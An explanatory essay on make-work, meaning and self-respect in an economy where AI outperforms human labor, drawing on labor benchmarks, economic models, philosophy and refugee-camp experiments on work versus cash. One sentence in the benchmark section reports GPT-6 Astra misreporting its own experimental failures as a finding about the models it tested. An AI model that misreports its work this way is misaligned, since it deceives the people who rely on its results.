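# Make-work, meaning and political power when AI outperforms all human labor

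## What is left for people to do when machines do every job better

Make-work is work that employers or governments create or keep mainly for the sake of the people who do it, even though the same output would cost less without them. Governments have created such jobs in depressions, unions have defended them against new machinery, and royal courts have given them to nobles. In each case the rest of the economy still ran on human labor, but progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made people ask what would happen if it no longer did.

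In this hypothetical, machines, including robots, do every job better than any person and at lower cost. People still own the machines and make the laws, and the machines produce enough to support everybody. Nobody has to work to keep society fed, but societies could still keep or invent jobs for people. Whether they should depends on whether work that nobody needs can give people meaning, earn them respect or preserve their say in government.

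### How close machines are in late 2026

No machines can yet do every job better than people. For work at a computer, the Remote Labor Index is a useful measure of how far AI has to go. It contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to animation. They total over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. Scale AI, the data company that built the index with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and has to deliver the finished product alone. Human judges then compare its work with a paid professional's. The main score, as described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is the share of projects on which judges rate the AI's work at least as good.

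*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a test of how many freelance jobs AI agents can complete. The best agent at the time, Manus, scored 2.5%, and UNU's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, about twice the runner-up's 8.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Four months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen about sixteenfold in roughly a year. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the latest jump enough on its own to show that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible for AI.

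Even so, the best agent fails more than half the projects, and even a perfect score would be far from machines doing every job better. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that tasks of this sort are well defined and self-contained, while a profession is not. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on messier tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria the group applies to employees, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in its own experiment, which caused 22% of the runs to return no answer, and then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six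 models, including the newest two, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard.

People also do a lot of work away from screens. Only about 37% of American wage and salary workers could work at home in 2024–25 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home*), so an index of remote work leaves out most jobs. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls the new model "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), but uses a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. Robots are further behind but improving. Anthropic has shown Fable 5.2 steering robots that solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap.

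### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

If machines did every job better, economists would still have a standard reason, comparative advantage, to think that people could find something useful to do. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task when doing it means giving up less of other things than it would for somebody else, and even a worker who is worse at everything has one in some task. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, framed the July scores as a contest between the growth of AI's capabilities and the growth of human comparative advantage.

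Suppose a commercial contract takes a person eight hours to draft and a machine one minute, while a bridge design takes a person 800 hours and a machine ten minutes. The machine is faster at both, but its advantage is ten times larger for bridges. If the person drafts the contract, the machine can use the minute it saves to complete a tenth of a bridge design. The person would complete only a hundredth of a design in those eight hours. Total output is therefore higher when the person drafts contracts, and an efficient economy would give them that work.

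The work pays very little, because a client who can get the contract from a machine for five cents will not pay a person more. If the job takes a person eight hours, that comes to about 0.6 cents an hour. A person can earn somewhat more by choosing tasks that save the most machine time per hour of human effort, but never more than the cost of the machine time that would replace them. For example, if bathing a patient takes a nurse an hour and a robot thirty minutes, at the same robot price of $3 an hour, the nurse can earn up to $1.50 an hour.

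That ceiling rises with the price of machine time. If machines were so scarce that a minute cost $200, the contract drafter could earn $25 an hour. Today's prices are closer to this second case than the example suggests. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that testers in the July round of the Remote Labor Index capped computing costs at $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for other models, a good part of the $200 that the median project pays. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page puts the model's cost at $26.54 per task on a suite of test questions. Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* observes that people keep doing work a machine could do whenever they are the cheaper option.

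In *We Won't Be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models the long run, assuming that a finite amount of computing power ("compute") can replicate every kind of work and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from accessory work, which does not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy or food, while accessory work might include the arts and fine dining.

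Restrepo shows that machines would end up doing every kind of essential, or bottleneck, work. If machines did half of this work and people did the other half, the machines' output would grow every year while the human output stayed flat. The resulting shortage would make it worthwhile to move compute into the human half. People may still do some bottleneck work alongside machines, but only accessory work can remain exclusively human.

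Once machines do all the bottleneck work, total output settles into a simple form:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate what all the workers do, and A is the output that one unit of compute yields. (Workers in purely human accessory jobs count for somewhat less than the compute it would take to replace them.) The most important feature of the formula is that it adds Q and H. In today's economy, machines and labor tend to multiply each other, so a worker with better equipment produces more and can earn more. In Restrepo's limit they only add up, so another data center doesn't raise anyone's wage. A worker earns A times the compute it would take to do the job, which is the general form of the five-cent ceiling. People in purely human accessory jobs earn less than that, because so many people already do this work that nobody bothers to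 automate it.

Labor's share of income therefore falls toward zero. Restrepo uses estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^54 for the compute that civilization might eventually build. Eight billion brains come to at most about 10^28, a tiny fraction of that compute. The limit is still far off, since Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21, well below the combined human total.

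This doesn't mean that workers as a group get poorer. Restrepo argues that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. To prove it, he imagines sending 1% of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they produced before. If that were more than their wages in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, so in an efficient market they would already have moved. The five cents in the example would therefore buy a great deal, because machines would have made nearly everything cheap. But the argument fails if workers and machines compete for something finite. The zone without AI needs fields, and if the owners of data centers and solar farms can outbid farmers for the land, wages could fall below the price of food. I think this is the argument's weak point, since an expanding machine economy would need land and energy.

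### Three kinds of job above the ceiling

People can still hold ordinary jobs if they accept wages below what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. A job that pays more than that requires some reason other than low wages to employ a person.

A law or contract can keep people in jobs that machines do better. A statute might require a human signature on every lease, or a union agreement might forbid layoffs. When such a rule makes an employer keep workers it no longer needs, the practice is called featherbedding. The state can also create jobs and pay for them by taxing the income machines generate. And some buyers want a person to do the work, as the audience for human chess does. This is called relational work.

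Relational work is not make-work, because the person is part of what the buyer pays for and no machine can supply that part more cheaply. Restrepo's model allows for little such work because it assumes that enough compute can make up for any missing "human touch". Restrepo asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked that touch. The argument is persuasive for medicine, but less so where the buyer wants the person rather than the result.

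If machines did every job better, jobs that the state invents would be make-work, because machines could tend the same park or sort the same archive for less. Such jobs aren't necessarily make-work today, since a public works crew may build a road as cheaply as anyone. Whether a job required by law or contract is make-work depends on the rule's purpose. Judges are not doing make-work if a country requires human judges to protect defendants, even when machines would be cheaper, but they are if the country keeps them so that they still have a salary. Real rules mix the two motives, and the people whose jobs are at stake have every reason to emphasize the public benefit.

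Three terms recur in the history of such jobs. A sinecure is a paid post with a title and few or no duties. Workfare is public work that people must do to receive a benefit. A job guarantee is a public promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one. The last two can involve the same work. If two men sweep the same street, the one who does it because the welfare office would otherwise stop his payments is on workfare, while the one who asked for the job and can quit without losing other support has a guaranteed job.

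### What a job gives besides pay

People who lose their jobs to machines may lose meaning, status and power as well as income. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) uses "meaning" to include a sense of purpose, self-fulfillment and direction in life. Status is the regard of other people, and power is influence over what one's society decides. A good job often provides all three, which makes them easy to confuse, but a person can have one without the others. Susskind cites a law of ancient Thebes that closed public office to anyone who had not kept out of trade for ten years, so a potter could love his craft and still be barred from office because of it.

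Agency is the ability to affect one's own life and the decisions of one's society through one's own choices. A secure income gives people much of the control they need over their own lives, but it does less to give them influence over society's decisions. Workers have often won that influence by threatening to stop work. In the economy Restrepo describes, that threat would have no effect: "If tomorrow half the population stopped working, no one would notice."

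The evidence on whether work gives people meaning is mixed. Susskind reviews a survey of seventeen rich countries in which 25% of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gives their lives meaning. About half of American workers say they get a sense of identity from their job, and almost 40% of people in Britain think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. Many studies do find that unemployment substantially lowers life satisfaction, even after researchers account for the lost income. But those studies come from societies where most adults work, and Susskind doubts that the relationship would hold where most do not.

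More money alone would probably not fill the gap. Stevenson compares survey answers from 132 countries and finds people in rich nations are more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones, but less likely to say their lives have an important purpose or meaning. Differences in religiosity account for the second finding. The choice of policy depends largely on whether something other than a job can supply what the job did. If it can, Susskind notes, a government can simply replace the lost income with cash; otherwise, there is a case for guaranteeing jobs.

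Stevenson describes a job as a bundle of attributes, of which income is only one. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who had helped study mass unemployment in the Austrian village of Marienthal in 1931, took the bundle apart. She called pay the manifest function of work, the one people take a job for, and listed five latent functions that come along with it:

- A structured day. A bus driver on the six o'clock shift knows when to get up, when to eat and when the weekend starts.
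- Social contact outside the family. A cashier talks every day to colleagues and customers she would never have invited home.
- Shared purpose. A bricklayer can walk past a school that forty people built and none of them could have built alone.
- Status. A man who tells a stranger that he is a nurse has given the stranger a fair idea of his place in the world.
- Regular activity. A warehouse worker has to get moving even on mornings when he would rather stay in bed.

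Make-work could supply some of these more easily than others. Any job with fixed hours and a common workplace gives people a timetable, company and something to do, even if nobody needs the output. A sinecure without duties offers little except status, and only while other people respect the title. Shared purpose is the hardest to supply, because bricklayers who know that machines could build the same school faster and for less money need a reason to lay bricks other than getting the school built.

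## Can a job known to be unnecessary give self-respect?

The political theorist Jon Elster argued in "Is There (or Should There Be) a Right to Work?" (1988) that a state defeats its own aim when it creates jobs in order to give people self-respect. Bricklayers might be proud of a school that machines could have built faster, but Elster doubted that governments could produce such pride on purpose. He was writing about unemployment in welfare states, but the reasoning applies to any job that exists for the sake of the person who holds it.

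*Work, Social Status and Self-Esteem* (Sogani, 2025) builds on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of self-respect. Recognition self-respect is a secure belief that one has a dignity nobody may violate, and it does not depend on having a job. Appraisal self-respect is confidence that one's aims and talents are worth something. Most people need some appreciation from others to keep that confidence, and a job is a common source of that appreciation. Elster's argument concerns appraisal self-respect, which many writers call self-esteem.

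### Elster's argument, premise by premise

Desmond (2025), in *Against the Right to Work, for the Right to Contribute*, restates the argument and credits it to Elster and to another critic of the right to work, Kildal. It comes down to four premises:

1. People get self-esteem from work largely because others esteem them for it.
2. Others esteem workers for producing something they want and for having earned their place.
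3. A job that the state creates to satisfy a right to work costs more than its output is worth.
4. Others know this, because a public job guarantee is highly visible.

If all four hold, other people see the job as a handout, and the worker can tell, so the job gives them little self-esteem. Desmond compares the problem to romantic love. Most people want to hear that somebody loves them, but hearing it would not be worth much if the other person had a duty to say it.

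The claim about cost holds for a job guarantee even though public employees build roads and nurse the sick. Howard's *Basic Income and Job Guarantees* (2005) explains that governments can justify jobs that cover their own costs or supply useful public goods without appealing to any right to work, and nobody in the debate objects to such jobs. A guarantee makes a difference only for people who are still unemployed after the government has created all of those jobs, and the extra jobs will need a permanent subsidy. People's Policy Project's *Only 1 in 3 Americans Work Full Time* (2018) adds that the tasks in a job guarantee have to be ones that the country can leave undone. People may end up in unpleasant, unnecessary jobs and be less happy than they would be on a decent unemployment benefit.

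Suppose a town pays a gardener $30,000 a year to look after its parks, though the residents would be willing to pay only $12,000 for the improvement. They may like the flowerbeds, but they and the gardener both know that the other $18,000 is support.

Desmond admits that the step from public knowledge to low esteem is "somewhat conjectural". Few countries have guaranteed jobs, so Desmond turns to research on preferential hiring, which suggests that its beneficiaries may think less of themselves and that others may suspect them of incompetence. The comparison is loose because colleagues may feel that a preferential hire took a better candidate's place, while a job that the state creates for one person displaces nobody.

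### What Arneson and other critics dispute

In *Is Work Special?* (1990), the philosopher Richard Arneson defended guaranteed jobs for able-bodied poor people who are out of work for long periods. He argued partly that aid given as a job instead of cash doesn't attract "nonneedy bohemians", people who could earn a living but would rather not. This reason doesn't depend on whether the job gives anybody self-respect, and it would matter much less if machines produced enough for everybody.

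Arneson then considers the objection that able-bodied people cannot respect themselves if they fail to earn their own keep in the market. Arneson can grant that the state subsidizes guaranteed jobs and that everyone knows it, but denies that self-respect has to depend on supporting oneself in the market. Arneson's encyclopedia article *Work, philosophy of* (1998) describes a view that supports this reply. On that view, satisfying the "self-support norm", the expectation that adults earn their own living, is only one of the goods that work can provide. Others include friendly company and self-expression, and none of them has to come first. The gardener whose work is worth $12,000 has met part of the norm, and still has colleagues and a chance to do the job well.

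Desmond reports two further replies from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. The first is that even if a guaranteed job brings less esteem than one won on merit, it surely brings more than no job at all. The second is that other people mostly judge how well somebody does a job, and care less about how they got it. The second reply seems right for long-serving workers. After ten years, the residents probably think of the gardener as the person who saved the rose garden, and few of them know which budget pays the wage.

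Desmond answers that none of this requires a wage. People esteem a volunteer firefighter for putting out fires, so a government could give everyone an income and, separately, a right to contribute without pay. This would cost less than guaranteeing jobs. Kildal's *The Social Basis of Self-Respect* (1998) likewise concludes that self-respect is a better argument for a basic income than for a right to work. Howard is more sympathetic to the worry behind job guarantees. No one wants to live a superfluous life, Howard writes, and a just society may have to spend something on creating positions that keep people from feeling superfluous. But those positions need not be paid jobs, and a job guarantee favors people with a taste for paid work over people who would rather have the money and the free time.

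The argument from cost is much weaker in an economy where machines make nearly everything cheap. The state could then afford stable, long-term jobs and work that suits people's interests, both of which Desmond considers too expensive to guarantee today. Elster's objection remains, because the state cannot buy other people's admiration.

### The Lego experiment

Elster's second premise suggests that people would care less about work when nobody wants the product. In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) tested something close to this with forty male Harvard students, who assembled 40-piece Lego figures. The first figure took about ten minutes and paid $2.00, and each one after that paid 11 cents less, until the rate reached two cents. The students' only decision was when to stop.

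Half the students saw their finished figures pile up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each finished figure apart while the student built the next one, then gave the same pieces back. The researchers called this the Sisyphus condition, after the king in Greek myth who has to roll a boulder uphill forever. Students whose figures piled up built 10.6 on average and earned $14.40, while those in the Sisyphus condition built 7.2 and earned $11.52. The median student stopped at a rate of $1.01 per figure in the first group and $1.40 in the Sisyphus group, so seeing their work taken apart raised the pay students required to keep building by about 40%.

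In the Sisyphus condition, even students who were good at the task seem to have lost interest in it. Among students whose figures stayed on the desk, fast builders made far more than slow ones (a correlation of 0.84 between speed and output). In the Sisyphus group, the correlation was only 0.25 and could have been due to chance.

In a companion experiment, 104 MIT students searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter "s". They earned 55 cents for the first sheet and five cents less for each one after. When the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it under the student's name, students completed 9.0 sheets on average. When the experimenter shredded the sheets unread, students completed 6.3. For a third group, the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking at them, and students completed 6.8, so ignoring the work discouraged people almost as much as destroying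 it.

The results support Elster only in part. Nobody wanted the Lego figures in either group, and the students could see that. If people needed a customer to take their work seriously, both groups should have lost interest early. Seeing the futility acted out in front of them put students off, and Ariely and colleagues conclude that a "thin veil" over it is enough to make people more willing to work. They also point out that the task wasn't entirely pointless, since the students knew they were helping with research.

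The experiment measured how long students would work for falling pay in a single session. It did not measure self-respect or the effects of months in a job; a field experiment in a Rohingya refugee camp comes closer to that. The Sisyphus condition also resembles digging holes and filling them in again, which is an unusually bad kind of make-work. In an automated economy, a gardener in a made-up job would still leave behind a tended park. The gardener's problem would be that a machine could have done the work for less, and the Harvard experiment did not test this, since no machine was building the same figures faster. The letter-searching result may be more useful for designing such jobs, because having a supervisor look at the work costs very little.

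### How many workers already think their jobs are useless

Some people feel useless in jobs that an employer willingly pays for. The anthropologist David Graeber claimed in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) that much of the workforce feels this way. He defined a bullshit job as one so pointless, unnecessary or harmful that even the person who holds it cannot justify it, though they feel obliged to pretend otherwise.

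Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'*, trace Graeber's numbers to two polls. In a 2015 YouGov poll, 37% of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world, evidently the source of Susskind's "almost 40%". In the Netherlands, 40% told a human resources firm that their job was not meaningful. Graeber argued that if 37% of jobs are pointless, and 37% of the rest exist to support them, more than half of all labor is wasted. But he also held that workers know best whether their own job is useful. By that standard, a cleaner who felt that cleaning a pointless office was pointless would already be counted in the first 37%.

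Making "a meaningful contribution to the world" is also a lot to expect of a job. A hairdresser could doubt that her job does this and still know that her customers leave happy. Far fewer people answer negatively when the question is about usefulness instead. Soffia and colleagues cite an analysis by Dur and van Lent of 2015 data from 37 countries, in which 8% of workers disagreed that their job was useful to society (10% in Britain). Their own study uses the European Working Conditions Surveys of 2005 to 2015, in which people reported how often they had the feeling of doing useful work. About one in twenty answered "rarely" or "never", according to the University of Cambridge, and the share was falling. The American Working Conditions Survey of 2015 gives a higher figure, 19%, but its question also covered making a positive impact on community and society.

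In the YouGov poll, manual workers were more likely than professionals and office staff to say that their job contributed nothing meaningful, and Dur and van Lent found the feeling of uselessness more common among assemblers, machine operators and cleaners. Graeber had expected to find useless jobs mainly among lawyers, managers and administrators, and had expected cleaners and manual laborers to know that their work mattered. Soffia and colleagues explain the survey results with Marx's idea of alienation, arguing that people come to see their work as useless when managers treat them badly or give them no chance to use their abilities. Working conditions probably aren't the whole explanation, because they account for only part of the feeling in the American data.

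These figures weaken the case that self-respect depends on demand for the work. An assembler may feel useless despite making something customers pay for, while most people in the occupations Graeber mocked don't feel useless. How an employer organizes the work seems to matter a good deal, and the organizers of make-work could do this well even if nobody needed the output. Doing it badly could do serious harm, since people who feel useless at work report much worse wellbeing, although unhappy people may also judge their jobs more harshly. All these surveys come from a time when few workers had seen a machine that could do their whole job.

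### Gans's model of the replaceable worker

A machine can change what a job means to people even if they keep it. The economist Joshua Gans models this in *Replaceable but Employed* (July 2026). Besides pay, workers in the model value producing something useful and the difference that their own performance makes. A pharmacist, for example, is glad that patients get the right medicine, and also glad to be the reason they get it.

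Now a company demonstrates a machine that can fill prescriptions just as well. The patients still get their medicine, so the work is as useful as before, but it no longer depends on the pharmacist. In the model, this loss occurs even if the pharmacy never buys the machine, as long as the machine is credible.

What happens next depends on wages. To illustrate with numbers that are not from Gans, suppose the pharmacist could take another job worth $300 a day to her, all things considered. She values the usefulness of her current job at $20 a day and the difference she makes at $40, so the pharmacy can keep her for $240. Once the machine exists, she loses that $40 and will stay only for at least $280.

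If wages adjust fully, the pharmacy raises her pay to $280. She is no worse off, and the pharmacy bears the loss. If she has an older contract that pays $290, the pharmacy doesn't need to offer more. She bears the whole $40 but stays, because the job is still better than the alternative. With a contract at $265, they share the loss. She can lose $25 before leaving becomes attractive, and the pharmacy has to add the other $15 to her pay.

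Suppose next that the machine costs $250 a day to run. It can now compete with the pharmacist because her cost has risen from $240 to $280. Its developer can charge the pharmacy almost $280 a day and keep nearly $30. The pharmacy pays about $40 more than it did before the demonstration, and the pharmacist has gone to her other job, which is worth the same to her as the old one was. The combined loss is $10 a day, not counting the cost of developing the machine.

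Gans calls the underlying problem a "meaning externality". An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, and here the developer lowers the value of human work without paying for the loss. Even pharmacies that never buy the machine, or their staff, lose the $40. Better technical quality also improves the output, but publicity alone only makes human work less valuable. A developer can therefore profit from showing off a machine before licensing it.

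The model also implies that developers have an extra incentive to automate jobs that people find meaningful, including some that pay less. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that such jobs are now more exposed. In estimates from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying and less meaningful, but that pattern had disappeared in estimates from 2023, when the jobs at risk included teaching and therapy. Advances in language models can explain the change without the incentive in Gans's model, but they do put more meaningful work at risk.

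Gans assumes that workers care about making a difference but does not measure how much. The pharmacy example also holds the value of the worker's alternative job at $300. If machines could do every job, that job would lose some of its meaning too. She would then have less reason to demand a raise, and workers would probably bear more of the loss themselves.

Gans's distinction shows a gap in Elster's argument, which treats making something people want as the same as being needed to make it. Make-work in an automated economy can be useful without being needed, since people still enjoy the park. The distinction is also a problem for Desmond's unpaid alternative. Desmond accepts that people have a "need to be needed", but if machines could put out fires better than people, a volunteer firefighter would be as replaceable as a paid one.

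### Who has to know

Elster's argument depends on other people's opinions, so it applies only if they know the job is unnecessary, or if the worker thinks they know. A clerk whose neighbors believe the job is needed can keep enjoying their esteem while knowing that it isn't. But that clerk has to keep up the pretense Graeber describes, which he considered damaging in itself. In Gans's model, other people's opinions make no difference. The pharmacist stops feeling needed once she knows about the machine, however much her customers admire her.

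Governments could try to make unneeded jobs less conspicuous. Howard quotes the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who objected to subsidy schemes that visibly mark unskilled workers' jobs as subsidized. Howard thinks a scheme could arguably avoid this. If the state paid part of the wages at an ordinary bakery, customers could not tell which bakers it was supporting. This protects people from their neighbors' contempt as long as most jobs are needed. It would not work if machines did every job better, because everyone would know that from daily experience.

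Knowing that your job is unnecessary may do less harm, though, if everyone else's is too. The word "handout" stings because other people earn their living, and Desmond concedes that the argument holds only in societies that look down on guaranteed jobs. If nobody's labor were needed, the gardener's neighbors would have no necessary jobs to compare with the gardener's. People also admire skill that machines have long surpassed, such as in chess, where players choose the difficulty for its own sake. Elster's objection therefore seems strongest while machines have replaced only some workers, and Gans's problem would be most widespread once machines could replace everyone.

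Even if a later society found other sources of self-respect, the transition could be hard. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) responds to philosophers who say that family, hobbies or civic life can replace the meaning people get from work. Scripter agrees that these can be sources of meaning, but argues that people form their identities around particular activities over many years, so a good substitute may be out of reach. A translator who loses a thirty-year career could enjoy singing in a choir without finding in it the meaning that translating had provided.

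## Paid work against cash in a Rohingya refugee camp

It is hard to tell from ordinary life whether money can replace a job, because people who lose their jobs usually lose their income too, and people who are already depressed may have more trouble finding work. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, avoided both problems by randomly giving some refugees a job and others the same amount of money without one.

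About 780,000 Rohingya, a minority from Myanmar, fled ethnic cleansing there in late 2017 and settled in camps in southern Bangladesh. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Employment and Cash Transfers on Psychosocial Wellbeing in Bangladesh*, formal employment was illegal for them, partly because the authorities wanted to discourage a long stay. Military checkpoints made it risky to look for informal work outside the camps. Aid organizations could pay refugees for short projects inside, but these jobs were scarce, and only 11% of the study's participants had worked in the previous month. On a standard questionnaire, 78% qualified as depressed.

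### The job and the lottery

The researchers recruited 745 people aged 18 to 45 who had not worked for two weeks and were willing to work for two months. They came from 149 camp neighborhoods, or blocks, with five participants in each. The researchers randomly assigned whole blocks to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- Control (33 blocks). Participants received 50 taka ($0.60) a week for answering a five-minute survey.
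- Cash (33 blocks). Participants received 450 taka ($5.30) a week for answering the same survey.
- Work (83 blocks). Participants received 150 taka for each day of work and worked three days a week on average, so they also earned about 450 taka.

The 450 taka a week was a lot of money in the camps. Participants had average savings of 195 taka, and the researchers estimate that the payment at least doubled what a refugee could consume.

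Four times a day, workers recorded what fifteen neighbors of their own sex were doing. Since many participants had never been to school, an artist drew worksheets with pictures of people napping, praying or waiting for rations, and workers put tally marks under the pictures. The job took about two and a half hours per working day. Interviewers checked the sheets every week for miscounts and copying, and they could withhold a week's pay from anyone who had made mistakes three weeks in a row, though they rarely had to. Workers completed at least 98% of the work every week, and after the first few weeks only about 5% made any mistakes.

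The researchers invented this job to study its effects on the people who did it, but recruiters, following a script, told workers that the project's purpose was to learn how refugees spent their days, and that with this knowledge "we will be able to help you and your community". They also described the job as a lottery prize, so workers knew that they had not won it on merit.

### What eight weeks of work changed

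The main outcome was an index of well-being with seven parts. The table shows what each part measured and how much it improved with work and with cash, compared with the control group. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. An improvement of 0.24 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile.

| Part of the index | What the survey asked about | Work | Cash |
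|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Nine symptoms, such as hopelessness and poor sleep | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stress | Days of feeling nervous, frustrated or unable to fall asleep peacefully | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Life satisfaction | Four statements about one's life | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Sociability | Conversations with adults on the previous day | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Self-worth | One's own value to family and community, next to the person one respects most | 0.14 | −0.09 |
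| Locus of control | Days of feeling that chance controls one's life | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Stability | How secure one feels now and expects to feel in five years | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The index is a weighted average of these parts. Work raised it by 0.21 units, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.29. Cash raised it by 0.06, but the interval of −0.04 to 0.15 includes zero. The difference between work and cash is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The job's effect on depression alone was almost as large as the gap at the start of the study between refugees who had lost someone close to them in the violence and those who had not (0.26).

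Cash raised people's life satisfaction nearly as much as work did, but it did little for their mood or sense of control. Someone who measured only life satisfaction would have concluded that cash was a decent substitute for work.

Workers probably didn't just exaggerate how well they felt to please their employer, because they also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, which are hard to fake, and the cash group had just as much reason to be grateful. Six weeks after the work and payments stopped, former workers still scored 0.16 units above the control group on a shorter version of the index, compared with 0.04 for the cash group.

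Locus of control is the part of the index closest to agency. Work raised it by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.39), so workers felt that chance had less control over their lives. That feeling can improve without any increase in a person's actual influence. The researchers had planned to include a more political measure, which let participants decide how to spend money on their community or leave the decision to somebody else. They dropped it from the index because the answers seemed to reflect how stressful people found the decision. The index therefore does not measure whether a job makes people want a say in public affairs.

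### Whether men gained more than women

The first version of *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) described the benefits of work as "concentrated among males". Innovations for Poverty Action's summary from the same year, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps*, added that women gained nearly as much from cash alone. The 2022 version of the paper omits the claim about men from its abstract and describes the evidence for it as suggestive in the main text.

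The later wording fits the numbers better. Among men, work raised the index by 0.23 and cash by 0.05, a clear difference. Among women, work raised it by 0.17 and cash by 0.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). But the analysis covered only 223 women and 503 men, so it could have missed a real difference between work and cash among women. The effect of work also did not differ reliably between men and women.

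Men ranked themselves as more valuable to their families when they had the job and, if anything, as less valuable when they received cash. Women's rankings rose by similar small amounts with either the job or the cash. The researchers suggest that men in this conservative community felt the loss of the breadwinner's role, and that a payment resembling a handout did not restore it.

### Who would work for nothing

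After the eight weeks, the researchers surprised workers with an offer of one more week. They explained that funds were running out and that they couldn't pay everyone the old wage. Each worker then said whether they would take the week at each of a series of wages, down to zero. A random draw set the wage, and workers got the job if they had said they would accept that wage. Under this method, a worker gains nothing by demanding more than the lowest wage they would accept. Someone who would work for 50 taka but demands 100 doesn't raise the wage, and loses the week if the draw is 70.

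Nearly everyone (97%) wanted the extra week, and about 70% of all workers would do it for no pay. The researchers then offered these volunteers a small fee to answer a short survey at the end of the week instead of working. Even at 200 taka, most of them, or about 55% of all workers, still preferred to work for free. Hussam and colleagues report in the published abstract that 66% were willing to forgo cash payments to continue working temporarily for free, a figure that presumably includes people who turned down smaller fees. Nearly everyone who had wanted the extra week completed it.

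These workers evidently wanted the work for more than the pay, whereas economists usually treat work as a burden that people accept in order to be paid. But the workers were giving up 200 taka only once, and it was less than half of what they had been earning in a week. Some may have wanted to help a friendly employer who had run short of money, and others may have hoped to get another job, although the researchers had told them there would be none. The researchers also warn against using the result to justify low wages. People who are not allowed to work elsewhere will accept very poor terms, which is a reason to set a minimum wage.

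### What it was about the job that helped

Jahoda's list of latent functions includes several possible explanations. The researchers could check some of them, though mostly without a separate experiment for each.

Workers seem to have benefited from doing the work, not just from having a job. Their schedules varied from week to week, so some answered the weekly survey soon after a working day and others several days later. Each additional day since they last worked was associated with well-being about 0.10 standard deviations lower and stress 0.06 standard deviations higher.

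Relief from boredom explains less of the benefit than one might expect. Workers reported as many idle hours as the cash group, and people who had been the most idle beforehand didn't benefit more. Oddly, two and a half hours of work did not show up in how people said they spent their days. The researchers suspect that the task, spread over four short rounds, took a few minutes from many other activities. Most participants did not track time by the clock, so the data may also be too rough to show the change.

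Social contact does not explain much of the benefit of work either. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than the cash group, and the extra conversations took place on days off. Having a structured day is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers gave some workers a calendar with all their working days marked and told the others their schedule one week at a time. This made no difference to how stable they felt, but both sets of workers had a schedule, so the comparison tests only the effect of knowing it further ahead.

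The best evidence is that work raised participants' ranking of their own value within the family by 0.17 standard deviations compared with cash. Their ranking within the community rose by a similar amount, but that effect largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for the family ranking. Although the job's stated purpose was to help the community, workers seem to have felt more valuable mainly at home. If so, helping the community may have mattered less than bringing home a wage.

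### The same job without pay

Three of the four researchers then tested this more directly in a larger trial. In *The Household at Work*, Hsu, Hussam and colleagues (2024) enrolled 2,513 married couples in the camps for six weeks and randomly chose the husband or the wife to take part. The trial had groups with paid work, cash or neither, and also a group that did the same surveying job without pay.

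Paid work helped again, though less than in the first trial. Men gained 0.11 standard deviations on a similar index and women 0.08. Unpaid work raised scores by only 0.02 for men and 0.01 for women. Cash alone also had little effect on men, while women gained about half as much from it as from paid work. IGC's *Impact of employment on wellbeing*, a summary by the researchers, reports that the advantage of paid work over cash was statistically reliable only for men.

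Given these results, the fact that 66% of people in the first trial were willing to work a week for free is weak evidence that unpaid work would have made them feel better from the start. They had already earned a wage for eight weeks, whereas the unpaid group in the second trial never received one.

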